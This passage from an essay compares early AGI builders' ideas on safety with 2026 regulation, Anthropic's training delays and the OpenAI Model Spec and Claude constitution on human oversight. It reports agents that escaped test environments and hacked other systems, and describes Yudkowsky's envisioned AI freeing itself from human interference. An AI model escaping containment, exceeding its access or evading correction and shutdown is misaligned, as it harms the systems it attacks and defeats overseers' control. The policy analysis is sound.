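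Meta was the best-known publisher of weights in 2023, and OpenAI released two open-weight models of its own in August 2025. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that continues, keeping a dangerous ability secret will only delay its spread, giving a company perhaps a year to prepare defences before people can download something similar.

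### Goertzel's network

Goertzel kept looking for a way to build AGI without putting a small group in charge. In a review of *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Goertzel (2015) objected to an "elitist strain of thinking", the idea that a chosen few should develop advanced AI in secret. He found it in Bostrom and, more openly, in Yudkowsky. He granted that their arguments about extinction had some logical basis, but thought the two men often showed only that a disaster was possible and then wrote as if it were likely. He also thought the danger came from machines that maximise a reward, not from AI in general. That is less reassuring now, because developers train the leading models partly by rewarding them.

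In 2017 he helped start SingularityNET, an online marketplace where AI programs can buy services from each other. A program that translates speech, for example, might pay another to transcribe it first. The network records payments on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single company has to run it. SingularityNET raised $36 million in December 2017 by selling digital tokens, and has since paid for Hyperon, a rewrite of OpenCog. In 2024 it agreed to merge its token with those of two other projects, one of which pulled out the next year.

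Neither the marketplace nor Hyperon has produced an AGI, or anything close to the leading companies' models. Goertzel is still central among researchers who share his goal, and he chairs the AGI Society's board, according to its *Leadership & Board* page. His approach would suit a mind made of many separate programs that trade results. But training a large model is easier with tens of thousands of chips in one place, and somebody has to own them. Tokens don't entirely remove the problem of ownership either, because a rich buyer can buy more of them, and so get more votes.

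### Inspectors, auditors and lawmakers

Hibbard predicted in 2003 that frightened voters would push politicians to act. That has roughly come true, and the European Union has gone furthest. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026).

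Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it took in that much every quarter for a year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or roughly ten days of the spending it has promised for the coming year. The power to close a market of some 450 million people is a stronger threat. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the law applies to a model when it goes on sale but not while its makers are still experimenting with it, which is when the builders of the 2000s expected a takeoff.

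Comparing the EU's law with Hibbard's proposal also shows how quickly a numerical limit can become outdated. A single NVIDIA H100, a chip introduced in 2022, is about as fast as the machines Hibbard wanted to regulate. The EU counts the total operations used to train a model and presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk" if they exceed 10<sup>25</sup>. One H100 would take over 300 years to perform that many.

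The United States has relied more on promises. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year. They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, these controls should keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

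An auditor the company hires is less independent than the inspectors Hibbard wanted, whom designers would have had to convince. The bills before Congress come closer to his idea. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who would inspect | Who could stop a model |
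|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard's milder scheme of 2003 | Never tried | Government inspectors on the design team | The government, by refusing a licence |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission | The Commission, by restricting sales |
| White House accord | Voluntary | An auditor the company hires | The company |
| Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act | Bill | The new regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval |
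| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

American officials have already stopped models without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare argued in October that this and similar pressure on OpenAI amounted to a "de facto" licensing system. Hibbard wanted licences too, but he wanted lawmakers to set the conditions in advance.

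He also wanted to wait for a breakthrough before regulating, and the timetable of the SAFE AI Act shows the risk of waiting. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. That is more than a third of the four years that models needed, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to go from hardly being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. Amodei compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

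Hibbard hadn't expected a leading builder to ask for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with roughly an employee's access to the company. Anthropic has already let some evaluators in. He also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Yudkowsky had challenged Hibbard to name one helpful rule that a government could enforce. The waiting period is a fair candidate because an inspector could check dates and computer records without understanding how to make an AI friendly, though the inspector would still have to judge which models were capable enough to count.

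Builders who write the rules for their own industry may write them to suit themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, but observes that Amodei's company is winning this one and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. This conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules, even if the proposals are good.

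### Slowing down when progress is serious

Legg suggested in 2009 that safety should become the priority once a team began to make serious progress. Anthropic's decisions in autumn 2026 are a partial test of this. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since about the summer, and that this had helped persuade him that companies must slow the pace of improvement. In his November essay, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

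One doubt about Legg's plan was whether a builder would recognise serious progress. Here a builder did, and accepted a six-week delay in response. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

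Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start in January with better methods than they had in November, which helps explain the gap between 42 days and three. The forecast also measures only how long the danger takes to arrive, so it leaves out the benefit if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on capabilities. This directly slows the self-improvement that defines a seed AI. The wait would make a 60-day round of improvement about a quarter longer, and a two-day round eight times as long. In practice the effect would be smaller, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Lifland predicts that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office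 work by about four. For the 60-to-90-day wait, he predicts delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. He warns that all these figures are very uncertain.

Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" was meant to have the AI hold back its own progress. With a waiting period, the company imposes the delay, so the AI doesn't have to agree to it, but the company must keep its own rule while rivals advance.

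Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is over how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded safe AI was impossible. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, Legg's order of work fails no matter how promptly a company responds, because the time between serious progress and dangerous AI is too short to finish the safety work.

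Legg's parent organisation could also have slowed all its teams together, whereas Anthropic can slow only itself. Amodei hopes that other companies will follow Anthropic's example, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up everyone else.

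### How much the machine may decide

Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to free itself from human interference, and he rejected an override for its programmers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long descriptions of how their models should behave, and both companies reject that kind of independence for now.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), the company explained that benefiting humanity is its own aim and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's firmest rules come first and developers and users can adjust the rest. The company argued that if models chose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would end up judging morality for everyone. It added that intelligence alone doesn't settle ethical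 trade-offs. In 2000, by contrast, Yudkowsky still thought that a superintelligence would probably discover the right ethics by itself.

The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec gives models more room for judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, asks them to understand people's intentions and values while remaining faithful to human oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the changes, includes the clearest example of how far this goes. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate lava cake. OpenAI considers it a mistake either to place the order without comment or to refuse. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would like to wait a little.

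This is nearly the opposite of collective volition. If Yudkowsky's Fred asked for the wrong box, a model following the Spec should tell him where the diamond is and let him choose. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, which forbids the model to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually want "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI applies the same reasoning to what a future society should choose. The drawback is that a person who ignores the warning gets the bad result.

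OpenAI also added a rule, which no user or developer can override, that models must accept monitoring, correction, replacement and shutdown by people with the authority to order them. A model may object through proper channels, but it may not hide information or evade oversight. The same limits apply to human control of future models. A model must also accept that its judgement can be wrong even when its confidence is high. This requirement addresses a weakness in *Creating Friendly AI*, whose AI would listen to its programmers only while it judged that they had information it lacked.

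A written rule works only if training instils it in the model. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. In 2003, Yudkowsky raised a similar objection to Hibbard's happiness-seeking machine.

Anthropic relies more on character. It wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for its model, Claude, to read, and calls the document the final authority on what it wants Claude to be. The document gives Anthropic's reasons at length, as the company explained in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), and several Claude models contributed to the text. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and regrets that OpenAI dropped "love humanity" from the Spec for reasons of style. Yudkowsky had also wanted an AI to understand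 the reasons behind its instructions well enough to supply any that were missing.

Anthropic lets Claude decide more than the Sysop's critics might have liked, but less than Yudkowsky intended. Claude may refuse to help with something it finds seriously wrong, even if Anthropic requests it. Voss would probably have welcomed this, since he feared an AGI with no mind of its own. But in the January 2026 text, Anthropic asks Claude to give human oversight priority over its own ethical views during the present stage of AI development. Claude may disagree openly, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction or shutdown. It can therefore decline to take part in a plan, but it can't stop people from carrying out the plan or retraining Claude.

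The companies differ most on what should happen later. OpenAI holds that people should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and the Spec sets no stage at which models take over that control. Anthropic says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. It also urges extreme caution about giving any AI great power that people couldn't take back, and wants to avoid such decisions for now. It has set no test for how much trust would be enough, so it will have to judge this itself, much as Yudkowsky's programmers would have had to judge when to stop overruling their AI. Both companies can also change their positions by editing their documents; OpenAI's October Spec was the eighth version in under two and a half years.
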